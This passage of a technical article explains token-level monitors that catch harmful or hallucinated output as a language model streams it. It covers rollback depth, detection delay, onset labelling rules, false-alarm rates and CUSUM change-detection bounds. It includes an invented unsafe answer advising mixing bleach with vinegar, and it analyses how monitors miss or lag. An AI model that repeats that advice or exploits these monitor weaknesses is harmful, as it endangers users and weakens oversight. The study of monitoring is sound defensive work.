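# Detection delay and rollback depth in token-level monitors for language models

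## How a monitor interrupts and rewrites text as it is generated

A token-level monitor is a program that scores a language model's response while the model is writing it and raises an alarm when it detects undesired content, such as harmful instructions, an invented fact, or a wrong step in a calculation. The surrounding system can then end the response, or delete the most recent text and have the model rewrite it. Ideally, this happens before the user has read the undesired content, which is difficult because the monitor has to judge sentences before they are finished.

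### One token at a time

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the model writes a wrong number at token 28, that number therefore becomes part of the input for every later token, and the continuation tends to build on it.

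Chat products usually show tokens as the model generates them, which is called *streaming*. Developers who use OpenAI's models receive the whole output at once by default, but they can turn on streaming to receive it in fragments. In the sample in OpenAI's documentation, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", each in a separate message. Streaming means users don't have to wait for the full output, but a bad token can be on the screen a moment after the model generates it.

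### The stored state, and why deleting text is cheap

Nearly all current language models contain attention layers, which use information about earlier tokens to process each new one. For every token, each of these layers computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory, in the *key-value cache* (KV cache). Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the work into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decode, each step reads all the stored keys and values and appends one new entry per layer. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they give a cache size of roughly 320 KiB per token, so a 60-token response adds about 19 MiB.

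Each token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the entries for tokens 1 to 27 are the same whatever comes at token 28. To take back tokens 28 to 38, the system drops their entries and keeps the rest. *ReplaySSM* (2026) describes this operation as moving a pointer to the end of the accepted text. That paper is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a method that uses less compute drafts several tokens and the main model discards the ones it rejects. A safety rollback can use the same operation. Deleting the entries takes almost no time, so most of the delay comes from writing the replacement.

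Rollback is harder in models with recurrent layers, which fold each token into one state of fixed size. *SpecLA* (2026) notes that such a state has no suffix boundary at which to cut. To go back, the system needs a saved copy of the state from the right moment, or an older copy from which it can replay the tokens in between. Many recent models combine recurrent and attention layers. In the model that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes, one saved recurrent state takes at least as much memory as about 4,000 tokens of attention cache, so the serving software normally saves copies only at wide intervals. To go back eleven tokens, the system may therefore have to restart from a much earlier point.

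### Checking a finished response, checking a partial one

The older way to moderate a model is to classify the complete text after the model finishes. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this full detection and point out that it leaves the operator with two bad options: stream the response and withdraw it after the user has already seen harmful text, or make the user wait for both the model and the classifier. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its library of output checks, offers developers the same two options and warns that violating text may briefly appear with streaming.

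Partial detection means running the check while the text grows. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give a compact definition. At step *t* the monitor takes the user's request *x*, the text so far *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> and the newest token *y*<sub>t</sub>, and returns a pair:

(*r*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = *f*(*x*, *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is a judgement, safe or unsafe, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is an action, continue or block. The formula leaves out every token after *t*, which can lead to two kinds of error. A monitor may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word even though the passage is about preventing overdoses. It may also miss a harmful response to a manipulated request, because the tokens can look harmless until there are enough of them to show their purpose. Waiting for more tokens helps with both errors, but the monitor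 is supposed to avoid waiting.

Checking in chunks is a compromise between the two practices. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the system holds each chunk until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately, scans it in the background, and blocks only what comes after a detection.

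### Reading the text, reading the model

Monitors also differ in what they take as input. A text monitor is a separate program, often a language model itself, that reads the same words the user will read. It works with any model, including one the operator can reach only over the internet, but it has to process the text a second time.

The other kind reads *hidden states*, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token when choosing the next one. Because the model already computes these vectors, the monitor can be a very small classifier, called a *probe*. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one that uses the hidden states to score the user's intent, unsafe content and hallucination (invented or unsupported claims) at every token. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant,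 and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe but averages its raw output over the last *M* tokens before converting it to a probability, so that one odd token does not set off an alarm.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) argues that a probe can in principle flag a response before the model generates the problematic tokens, because the signal is already present while the model processes the prompt. It also argues that a text classifier cannot do this. That second claim seems too strong, because a text monitor that reads the prompt can also guess what is coming, though with less information.

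How quickly a monitor can stop generation also depends on the software that runs it. Khatri's software can run a probe inline, where generation waits for the probe's result, or asynchronously, where the probe only observes. Even an inline probe can't always stop generation immediately. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token follows the one that triggered the probe.

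### The loop, on one response

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full cycle of detecting, rolling back and regenerating. The system withholds the latest *b* tokens from the user. A guard model scores all the text so far, including the withheld tokens, every *b*/2 tokens, because checking after each token would add too much overhead. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the *b* withheld tokens, rolls the KV cache back *b* steps, and has the model generate *b* new tokens under a corrective intervention. It repeats this until the guard accepts the result or it reaches a fixed number of attempts.

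An invented case shows where the delays come from. A user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. Left alone, the model would write these 60:

In this example of unsafe model output, a monitor should interrupt the instruction to mix bleach with vinegar, because the mixture releases toxic chlorine gas: "Open the window and put on gloves before you start. Scrub the loose mould off with a stiff brush and rinse the tiles. For stains that remain, mix bleach with white vinegar in a bucket, which makes the bleach work faster. Spread it over the grout, leave it for ten minutes with the door closed, then rinse with cold water."

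Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. The *onset*, the first token of the undesired content, is token 28, "mix", if the labelling rule is to mark the start of the dangerous instruction. (A different rule would pick "vinegar", four tokens later, and the choice changes every number that follows.)

The monitor in this example reads text and runs after every fourth token, so its *check interval* is 4. It counts a score of 0.8 or more as high, and its *debounce* rule requires two high scores in a row before the monitor interrupts.

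| Last token read | Text ends in | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | "For" | 0.03 | none |
| 28 | "mix" | 0.11 | none |
| 32 | "vinegar" | 0.86 | first high score |
| 36 | "which" | 0.93 | second in a row: alarm |

The *alarm* is at token 36, the last token the monitor had read when its rule was met. The *detection delay* is the alarm position minus the onset position, which is 8 tokens here, and the debounce rule accounts for half of it. A probe that picked up an early sign in the hidden states and fired at token 24 would have a delay of −4. If the monitor's scores had never met the rule during the response, the result would have been a *miss*.

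The model keeps generating while the monitor computes its answer. The monitor takes as long as the model needs to write two tokens, a *verdict lag* of 2, so the model has written token 38 by the time the system can act. The system keeps the latest six tokens, here 33 to 38, in a *buffer* that the user cannot see yet, so the user has read up to token 32. Of the tokens the user has read, 28 to 32 are undesired. These five *exposed tokens*, "mix bleach with white vinegar", contain all of the dangerous advice. A buffer of eleven tokens would have hidden all five.

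Once the monitor detects a problem, the system can stop the response, as Anthropic's Claude models do by default. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response then ends with a marker that classifiers have intervened, and the developer must reset the conversation before continuing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that developers should discard any partial output, and describes a variant in which a second model takes over. If the response is streamed, the second model continues from the partial text, and nothing the user has received is withdrawn. In the bathroom case, that text would already include the bleach and vinegar, and the second model would have to contradict it. Without streaming, the partial text is removed and the second model starts the answer over.

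The system can instead roll back. If it returns to the last full stop before the onset, after "rinse the tiles" at token 23, it deletes tokens 24 to 38 and their cache entries, a *rollback depth* of 15. Nine of those tokens were already on the screen, so the user sees them disappear.

Next comes *regeneration*, from token 24 onward. If the model picks the most probable token every time and nothing else has changed, it will write the same thing again, so systems of this kind change something. Hu and colleagues have the model write a short criticism of its own previous output, which then steers what follows. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) adds a correction to the hidden states instead. Suppose the second attempt goes like this:

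> For stains that remain, use diluted bleach alone. Never mix it with vinegar, because the two together release chlorine gas. Leave it for ten minutes, then rinse with cold water.

The monitor keeps running. It gives a score of 0.82 at token 36, which is again "vinegar", but only 0.27 at token 40, "together". Without a second high score, it raises no alarm. The debounce rule, which added four tokens of delay the first time, has now kept the system from deleting a correct safety warning. The text passes through the buffer to the user, six tokens behind the model. After a final check at token 53, the system releases the rest, so the user receives 53 of the 68 tokens the model wrote.

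An alarm on that warning would have been a *false alarm*. How frequent false alarms seem depends on whether they are counted per token or per answer. Suppose a monitor passes 10,000 clean tokens on average before it fires wrongly. That mean is its *average run length*, and it corresponds to a *false alarm rate* of one in 10,000 tokens. If answers are 500 tokens long, the monitor interrupts about one clean answer in twenty.

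### How late, and how far back

The later the alarm, the further back the system has to go to remove all the undesired text. The rollback must cover at least the detection delay, the verdict lag and the onset token, or 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 tokens in the example. If the system had deleted only its six-token buffer, the model would have resumed right after "mix bleach with white vinegar", with the bad instruction still in its input.

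However, the system has no direct way to detect that the number is 11. It records when the alarm came and must estimate where the error began. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* goes back a single token, which is enough only if the alarm falls on the error itself. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), which applies the same loop to program code, checks after each statement. If its first estimate of the error's location fails, it goes back to the statement containing the token with the highest model uncertainty. A fixed depth works if the monitor is always eight tokens late. But if the delay varies, say from two tokens on one response to forty on the next, any fixed depth will leave bad text in some responses and discard good text in others.

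## Where undesired content begins and how the delay is counted

In the bathroom example, marking the onset at "vinegar" instead of "mix" would have halved the delay. Researchers use very different rules to place the onset, so a published delay means little unless the rule is also reported.

### Five rules applied to one response

Here is another invented case, on a harmless topic. A customer asks a bookshop's assistant whether a mystery novel is any good. The shop has told the model not to give away endings, so the undesired content is a spoiler. Each word again counts as one token, and the response has 60:

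> The story takes place in a snowed-in hotel, and the first half moves slowly. The ending is worth the wait. When the lights come back on, everyone suspects the cook, but the killer turns out to be the hotel's doctor. It's best read in winter, with the curtains closed and a hot drink.

Suppose a monitor raises its alarm at token 41, "be".

**A human marks the first explicit token.** In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the explicitly unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and took the first marked token as the onset. In the review, only "doctor" at token 45 identifies the killer, so the alarm four tokens earlier has a delay of −4. This rule tends to put the onset late, at the word that completes the undesired content. It also requires responses in which annotators can identify such a word, and Fang and colleagues sampled ones where the unsafe part was easy to locate.

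**A judge marks a span or a sentence.** For the first phase of their training data in *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) had a judge model quote the first passage that makes a response unsafe. The onset is the first character of that quote. A judge would probably quote "the killer turns out to be the hotel's own doctor", which starts at token 36 and gives a delay of 5. If the judge marks whole sentences, the onset moves back to "When" at token 25, and the delay is 16.

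**Most sampled continuations are unsafe.** The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of moderation models, derives token labels for training by sampling. At each token, several language models continue the response from that point, and a classifier judges every completed version. The onset is the smallest *i* that meets two conditions:

- at least 85% of the continuations from tokens 1 to *i* come out unsafe or controversial;
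- a second model, which reads only tokens 1 to *i* and has instructions not to guess what follows, finds the text unsafe already.

The developers chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. They added the second condition because some models will continue a risky conversation harmfully whatever the last word was, so sampling alone would flag harmless words. In the review, suppose 90% of continuations give away the ending from token 37, "killer", onward. The second model also flags the spoiler at token 39, because "everyone suspects the cook, but the killer turns out" already implies that the cook is innocent. The delay is 2 tokens.

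**The onset is built into synthetic text.** For their second training phase, Lenin and colleagues generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew where the two joined. If the review came from such a pipeline, with its first two sentences as the safe piece, the onset would be token 25 and the delay 16. Lenin and colleagues call these onsets exact. The label does mark the join exactly, but a continuation can begin with harmless words such as "When the lights come back on", and the labeled onset then comes before the harm.

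**There is no onset, only expected harm.** Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train their monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast. For a request *x* and a partial response *y*<sub>≤t</sub>, the target is

*V*(*x*, *y*<sub>≤t</sub>) = E[ harm(*x*, *y*<sub>≤t</sub> + continuation) ]

where harm is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed text, and E is the average over likely continuations. In their main setup, they estimate it from sixteen continuations, four from each of four models. For the review, the value might be 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.4 at "wait" (a model that has just praised the ending may go on to describe it) and 0.9 at "killer". Nothing in this sequence has to count as the beginning, so the alarm has no delay. One could declare the onset to be the point where the value passes 0.5, but then the delay depends on the choice of 0.5.

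| Labelling rule | Onset | Delay of an alarm at token 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks the first explicit token | 45, "doctor" | −4 |
| Sampled continuations, confirmed by a judge | 39, "out" | 2 |
| Judge quotes the span | 36, "the" | 5 |
| Judge marks the sentence | 25, "When" | 16 |
| Join in synthetic text | 25, "When" | 16 |
| Expected harm | none | undefined |

The spread is 20 tokens, which is more than the differences between monitors that papers usually report.

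People also disagree about where undesired content begins. The Qwen3Guard developers found agreement on single tokens so low that they had annotators mark sentences for the test set, and they still discarded responses with inconsistent labels, which left 813 final answers. Lenin and colleagues leave a response out of training when two judges disagree about it. Because of these exclusions and the easy-to-locate sample of Fang and colleagues, the data mostly covers clear-cut onsets. Delays could be quite different on text that turns bad gradually.

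### The rule a monitor learned

Labelling rules also affect when monitors fire, because many monitors are trained on labelled onsets. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) takes its training onsets from Qwen3Guard's streaming monitor. The onset is the first flagged token that is immediately followed by another flagged token. This rule yields an onset in 88.4% of the unsafe training responses. In the other unsafe responses, the intermediate positions count as safe.

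Li, Sheng and colleagues tried several ways to label tokens for FineHarm, the dataset behind their streaming monitor SCM. One compared how probable each token is under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. Another had a language model delete words until the response became benign. They chose a grammatical heuristic that labels content words as harmful and skips function words such as "the" and "of", because a small monitor trained on those labels classified responses best. This result is a reason to expect accurate classification of responses, but it does not show that the labels mark the right tokens.

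Fang and colleagues report that both SCM and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard monitor fired systematically earlier than the human-marked onsets. They attribute this to overfitting on keywords, which may well be right. But a monitor trained to fire when most continuations turn out badly, or at any content word in a harmful passage, should fire before the first explicit token even if it has learned its labels perfectly.

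### How much clean text comes first

A monitor can only fire too early if there is clean text before the onset. Two analyses differ widely on how much there usually is. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each response, and only 1.25% of these words were among the response's first ten. In the first-phase corpus of Lenin and colleagues, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses (97.8%) were harmful from the first token.

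Part of the gap comes from the labelling rule. Suppose the bookshop's assistant had begun, "Since you asked, the killer in this one is the hotel's own doctor." The first spoiling word is the thirteenth, outside the first ten. A judge who has to quote the offending passage might quote the whole sentence, which puts the onset at the first token. Kavumba and colleagues found that annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the responses in the Qwen3Guard test set. A first sentence often runs well past ten words, so the same response can have its onset at the first token under one rule and after the tenth word under the other.

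The data source probably matters at least as much. The Kelp analysis is part of a project that collected responses from ten instruction-tuned models, which often begin their answers to harmful requests with a disclaimer. In one worked example, Qwen3-8B's response opens by describing the exercise as hypothetical and defensive, and gives concrete technical steps only later. Lenin and colleagues got their harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering at once. Neither team applied its rule to the other's text, so the effect of the rule can't be separated from that of the data source. For a public chat product built on a safety-trained model, the late onsets in the Kelp analysis seem the better guide.

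You can't use a corpus to test timing if nearly every harmful response in it is harmful from the first token. A monitor could judge only the user's request, fire at token 1 and score a delay of zero. Lenin and colleagues found that their first-phase monitor had learned something close to this. On responses with a clean opening, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset. In their second-phase corpus, 51.2% of the unsafe responses therefore begin with safe text.

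### Four ways to report timing

The onset is at token *o*, the alarm is at token *a*, and the last token of the response is *T*. The most common measure is the **delay among detected cases**, the mean or median of *a* − *o* over the responses in which the monitor fired. It leaves out misses, which can make a worse monitor look faster.

Suppose two monitors are tested on ten harmful responses, five blatant and five subtle, each with 200 tokens after the onset. Monitor A catches the blatant ones after 6 tokens and the subtle ones after 40, so its mean delay is 23. Monitor B also catches the blatant ones after 6 tokens but never fires on the subtle ones, so its mean delay among detected cases is 6. B looks almost four times as fast as A, although it isn't faster on any of the responses.

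The **delay with misses charged** corrects this by counting each miss as a delay of the remaining length, *T* − *o*, as if the alarm had come at the last token. A stays at 23, and B rises to (5 × 6 + 5 × 200) / 10 = 103. This reasonably approximates what the user reads, but the delay counted for a miss grows with the length of the test responses, so a figure from one test set doesn't apply to another.

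Median delays that leave out missed responses can also mislead when comparing real monitors. Zibakhsh and colleagues ran several monitors on the 813 Qwen3Guard test responses, with thresholds set so that at most a fixed share of safe responses triggered an alarm. With a 5% limit, Qwen3Guard's smallest streaming monitor and the probe SingProbe both had a median delay of 7 tokens, but the Qwen3Guard monitor detected 84.7% of the unsafe responses and SingProbe 71.8%. With a 1% limit, SingProbe had the shorter median delay, 12 tokens against 17, but it detected only 48.5% of the unsafe responses, against 61.0% for the Qwen3Guard monitor. If a miss counts as later than any alarm, SingProbe's median response is a miss, so the Qwen3Guard monitor has the shorter median delay.

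Another option is to sort responses into **on time, late and miss**. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes no later than the end of the sentence that annotators marked, and as late if it comes after that. They use the end because such sentences usually open with neutral words. By this measure, their 8-billion-parameter monitor was on time for 92.6% of the responses, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%. These shares cover every response, including misses, but there is no category for alarms that come too early. Every response in this test is unsafe, so a monitor that fired at the first token of every response would be on time for 100% of them. Kavumba and colleagues therefore report false alarms on a separate set of benign responses, 4.5% for the same monitor. The *exact hit* rate in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* counts only alarms inside the marked sentence, so it penalises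 early alarms except where the marked sentence is the first one and no alarm can come before it.

The choice of sampled continuations affects how often a monitor raises the alarm on time. When Kavumba and colleagues built their training targets from continuations by Llama 3 8B alone, the monitor was on time for 93.8% of the responses. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, it was on time for 85.9%, and late alarms rose from 1.6% to 6.3%. Using the worst continuation as the target instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on the benign set from 4.5% to 6.8%. "Expected harm" therefore depends on which model generates the continuations and how their harm is summarised.

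Finally, **relative position** divides the alarm's token number by the length of the response, so an alarm at token 41 of 60 is at 0.68. Fang and colleagues plot the distribution of these values for each monitor alongside the distribution of human onsets. Dividing by length puts short and long responses on one scale, but a gap of 0.05 is 5 tokens in a 100-token response and 50 in a 1,000-token one. Matching distributions are also weak evidence of good timing, because a monitor that fired early on half the responses and late on the other half could produce the same curve as the onsets.

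Some papers count the delay in sentences. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor detects 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. This count starts at the beginning of the response, so it measures how soon the monitor fires but not whether the harm had begun. Token counts for the same text also vary because models split text differently, so Kavumba and colleagues mapped all monitors to the token positions of one model family before comparing them.

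### False alarms per token and per response

Lowering a monitor's threshold can shorten its delay but also raise its false alarm rate, so the two should be reported together. The false alarm rate can be measured per token or per response, and the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a monitor fires wrongly on 1% of clean tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it never fires during a clean response of *n* tokens is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 120 tokens, that is 0.30, so about 70% of clean responses trigger an alarm. For 500 tokens, over 99% do. To keep false alarms to 5% of clean 120-token responses, the monitor can fire wrongly only about once in 2,300 tokens.

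Assuming that errors are independent overstates the share of interrupted responses, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and false high scores tend to come in runs. If the wrong scores in this example always came in runs of ten, the same 1% of tokens would interrupt only about 11% of the 120-token responses. But runs also make a debounce rule less useful. Requiring two high scores in a row would cut the share of interrupted responses from 70% to about 1% if errors were independent, but would hardly change it if they came in runs of ten.

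Li, Wu and colleagues show that a monitor that looks acceptable on finished text can do much worse when it can raise an alarm at any token. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, an earlier monitor called ShieldHead scored 0.59 when only its verdict at the last token counted and 0.33 when an alarm at any token counted. Counting every token can only add alarms, so the share of harmful responses caught cannot have fallen, and the whole loss must come from false alarms.

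Rates per response avoid this problem, but they depend on length. If errors are independent and the rate per token stays the same, a monitor tuned to interrupt 5% of clean 100-token responses would interrupt about 40% of clean 1,000-token responses.

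## The shortest delay that is possible

*Quickest change detection* is the problem of finding the shortest possible detection delay for a fixed false alarm rate. Statisticians worked on it long before language models existed, mainly for quality control in factories, where an inspector wants to notice quickly that a machine has started making faulty parts.

### Adding up the evidence

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic problem. Observations *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>, and so on arrive one at a time. They come from one probability distribution, *f*<sub>0</sub>, until some unknown moment, and from another, *f*<sub>1</sub>, from then on. After each observation, a *stopping rule* determines whether to raise an alarm, using only the observations so far. It should fire soon after the change and rarely before it. For a token-level monitor,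 the observations are measurements on each token, *f*<sub>0</sub> describes clean tokens, *f*<sub>1</sub> describes undesired ones, and the change is the onset.

The evidence in one observation *x* is its *log-likelihood ratio*:

ℓ(*x*) = ln( *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) )

This is positive if the value is more probable for an undesired token than for a clean one, and negative if it is less probable. In 1954, the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a procedure that adds up such evidence but never lets the total fall below zero. It is known as the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*:

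*W*<sub>n</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>n−1</sub> + ℓ(*X*<sub>n</sub>)), starting from *W*<sub>0</sub> = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when *W*<sub>n</sub> reaches a threshold. Without the floor at zero, a long clean passage would build up a large negative total, and the undesired tokens would first have to cancel it.

Suppose a model summarises a web page that gives only a museum's opening days, and writes, "The museum opens daily, offering free valet parking." The parking is invented, so the onset is token 5, "offering". A monitor gives each token a score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean tokens and 2 for invented ones, so ℓ(*x*) is 2*x* − 2.

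| Token | Score *x* | Evidence 2*x* − 2 | Running total *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "The" | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 "museum" | −0.8 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3 "opens" | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 "daily" | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 "offering" | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 "free" | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 "valet" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 8 "parking" | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm comes at token 8, which is a delay of 3. A threshold of 0.5 would have produced a false alarm at "opens". (A running total of this kind can also trigger a rollback, as in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026).)

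A monitor that tested each token separately would need a cut-off of 2.33 to pass 100 clean tokens on average before a false alarm. None of the eight scores reaches that cut-off, which is partly luck. With distributions this far apart, adding up evidence across tokens shortens the delay by less than one token on average, but it helps much more when undesired tokens differ only slightly from clean ones. If invented tokens scored 0.5 on average instead of 2, the single-token rule would take about 30 tokens to fire and CUSUM about 15, at the same false alarm rate.

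### The bound

On undesired tokens, the average of ℓ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions:

*D*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *f*<sub>0</sub>) = ∫ *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) ln( *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) ) d*x*

The unit is the *nat* because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. In the museum example, it is 2 nats per token.

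Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, looked for simple rules that are close to the best possible. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to his work, he was the first to treat the problem as a worst-case one: among all rules with an average run length of at least γ, find the one with the smallest expected delay when both the time of the change and the observations before it are as unfavourable as they can be. Every such rule satisfies

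delay ≥ ln γ / *D*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *f*<sub>0</sub>)

apart from a correction factor that approaches 1 as γ grows. The idea behind the formula is fairly simple. Each undesired token adds *D* nats of evidence on average, and a rule has to wait for about ln γ nats if it is to fire wrongly only once in γ tokens. For γ = 100, ln γ is 4.6, which is where the threshold in the example came from, and the bound is 4.6 / 2 = 2.3 tokens. Because of the logarithm, a stricter limit on false alarms costs surprisingly little. At one false alarm in 10,000 tokens, the bound only doubles, to 4.6 tokens.

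Lorden also showed that Page's procedure reaches this bound in the limit of large γ. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that it is optimal outside that limit too. So if both distributions are known and the observations are independent, no procedure is better than CUSUM.

For delays of one or two tokens, the formula is only a rough guide. In the museum example, the single-token rule with a cut-off of 2.33 fires on 37% of invented tokens, so its average delay is 1.7 tokens, which is below the formula's minimum of 2.3. Part of the discrepancy arises because Lorden counted an alarm on the onset token as a delay of 1, while Xie and colleagues count it as 0.

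### A test on invented facts

Xie (2026) argued in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should run change-point alarms on deployed language models, for example to detect that hallucinations have become more frequent since an update. Itkin (2026) applied the same idea inside a single response in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treating the first hallucinated token as the change point.

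The data came from RAGTruth, a corpus of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. Its test set has 2,700 responses, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucinated span. In the training set, a clean token was followed by a hallucinated one 0.44% of the time, and a hallucinated token was followed by another 90.7% of the time. Hallucinations therefore start rarely and usually continue for a while, so it is reasonable to treat the start of one as a change.

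Itkin described each token by 33 numbers: statistics of the text, scores for whether the source supports the claim, and log-probabilities. The estimated divergence between hallucinated and clean tokens was about 3.5 nats. At an average run length of 100, the lower bound on delay is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Itkin compared five detectors, with thresholds set to give them all the same average run length:

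- a CUSUM that assumes every feature follows a normal distribution;
- a linear classifier (logistic regression), which judges one token at a time;
- boosted decision trees, which also judge one token at a time but can pick up nonlinear patterns;
- a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens;
- the same recurrent network with its output fed into a CUSUM.

| Detector, at an average run length of 100 | Mean delay among caught onsets | Onsets caught |
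|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with normal distributions | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Linear classifier | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The best delay is about nine times the bound, and it covers only the 24% of onsets that the detector caught. When misses also count toward the delay, the delays range from 56 to 66 tokens. This is a spread of only 10 tokens, although the linear detector and the best recurrent detector differ by 19 tokens on the onsets they catch.

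De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that Itkin's evaluation gives no credit for alarms before the onset, so these also count as misses. This probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM caught more onsets, 32% instead of 19%, when Itkin made the threshold stricter by raising the average run length from 50 to 200. A stricter threshold can only delay or remove an alarm, so the additional catches must come from responses on which the detector had previously fired too early. Some of the onsets counted as missed therefore had a false alarm in the clean text before them.

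De Negri and colleagues compare their own monitors with alarms raised at random, and the same comparison is useful here. Responses in Itkin's test set average 126 tokens. If the onset came in the middle of a response of that length, a detector that ignored the text and fired at random once per 100 tokens would raise no alarm in the clean half 53% of the time, and would then fire in the second half 47% of the time. It would catch about 25% of onsets, with a mean delay of 28 tokens. This is a rough estimate, because real onsets fall anywhere and real false alarms cluster. Still, the linear classifier looks hardly better than chance. The recurrent detectors are clearly faster than chance, but they don't seem to catch many more onsets. Of the five detectors, the boosted trees seem the most likely to be catching onsets that chance would not.

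An average run length of 100 is also much too short for a real product. Keeping false alarms to 5% of clean responses of this length requires an average run length of about 2,300, which raises the bound to only 2.2 tokens. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a bound directly for streams of a fixed length, and that bound also depends on the length only through its logarithm. For real detectors, the stricter setting would probably add far more than a token of delay, because many of them already miss most onsets at the laxer one.

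### Better scores, and why recalibration doesn't help

About two thirds of the reduction in delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from better scores for individual tokens, and about a quarter came from accumulating scores across tokens. The linear classifier and the boosted trees both ignore token order, and the trees were 12.9 tokens faster. Feeding the trees' output into a CUSUM, which accumulates the scores, reduced the delay by another 4.5 tokens. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network reduced it by a further 1.9, which is within the noise. Over five training runs with different random seeds, accumulation reduced the delay by 3.4 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These steps compare averages over different sets of caught onsets, so I would treat the exact shares with some caution, but a large effect of the score is plausible.

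To explain the remaining gap, Itkin extended the bound to detectors that accumulate some score other than the true log-likelihood ratio. Let *Y* be the amount that a token adds to the running total, negative on average for clean tokens and positive for undesired ones. The delay is then roughly

ln γ / *I*, with *I* = ω · E<sub>1</sub>[*Y*]

where E<sub>1</sub>[*Y*] is the average of *Y* over undesired tokens, and ω is the positive number for which e<sup>ω*Y*</sup> averages exactly 1 over clean tokens. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and *I* equals the divergence *D*. Itkin proved that no score can have a higher *I* than that. The recurrent network's score has an *I* of 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5, which gives a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens instead of 1.3.

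Developers often recalibrate a classifier so that, for example, the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the log-odds by the same constant, which can't make a detector faster. If every step of the running total is half as large, the threshold for the same average run length is also half as large, so the alarm comes at the same token ("parking" in the museum example). A more flexible recalibration, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others, raised *I* by only 12%.

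Itkin also tried to improve the score itself. One attempt added a training penalty for scores that vary a lot on clean tokens. The scores varied less, but the gap between the scores of clean and hallucinated tokens shrank in proportion, and the delay stayed the same. Another added features that compare the response with five alternative responses to the same prompt. Itkin estimated that these features carried new information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

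The likely reason is that hallucinated tokens differ from clean ones more in the spread of their features than in the averages. The shift in the averages accounts for only 0.40 nats, which alone would put the bound near 12 tokens. A detector that adds up a single score relies mostly on such shifts. When Itkin built a CUSUM on the change in spread, it caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, though only for responses from open-weight models.

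### How far to trust the 1.3 tokens

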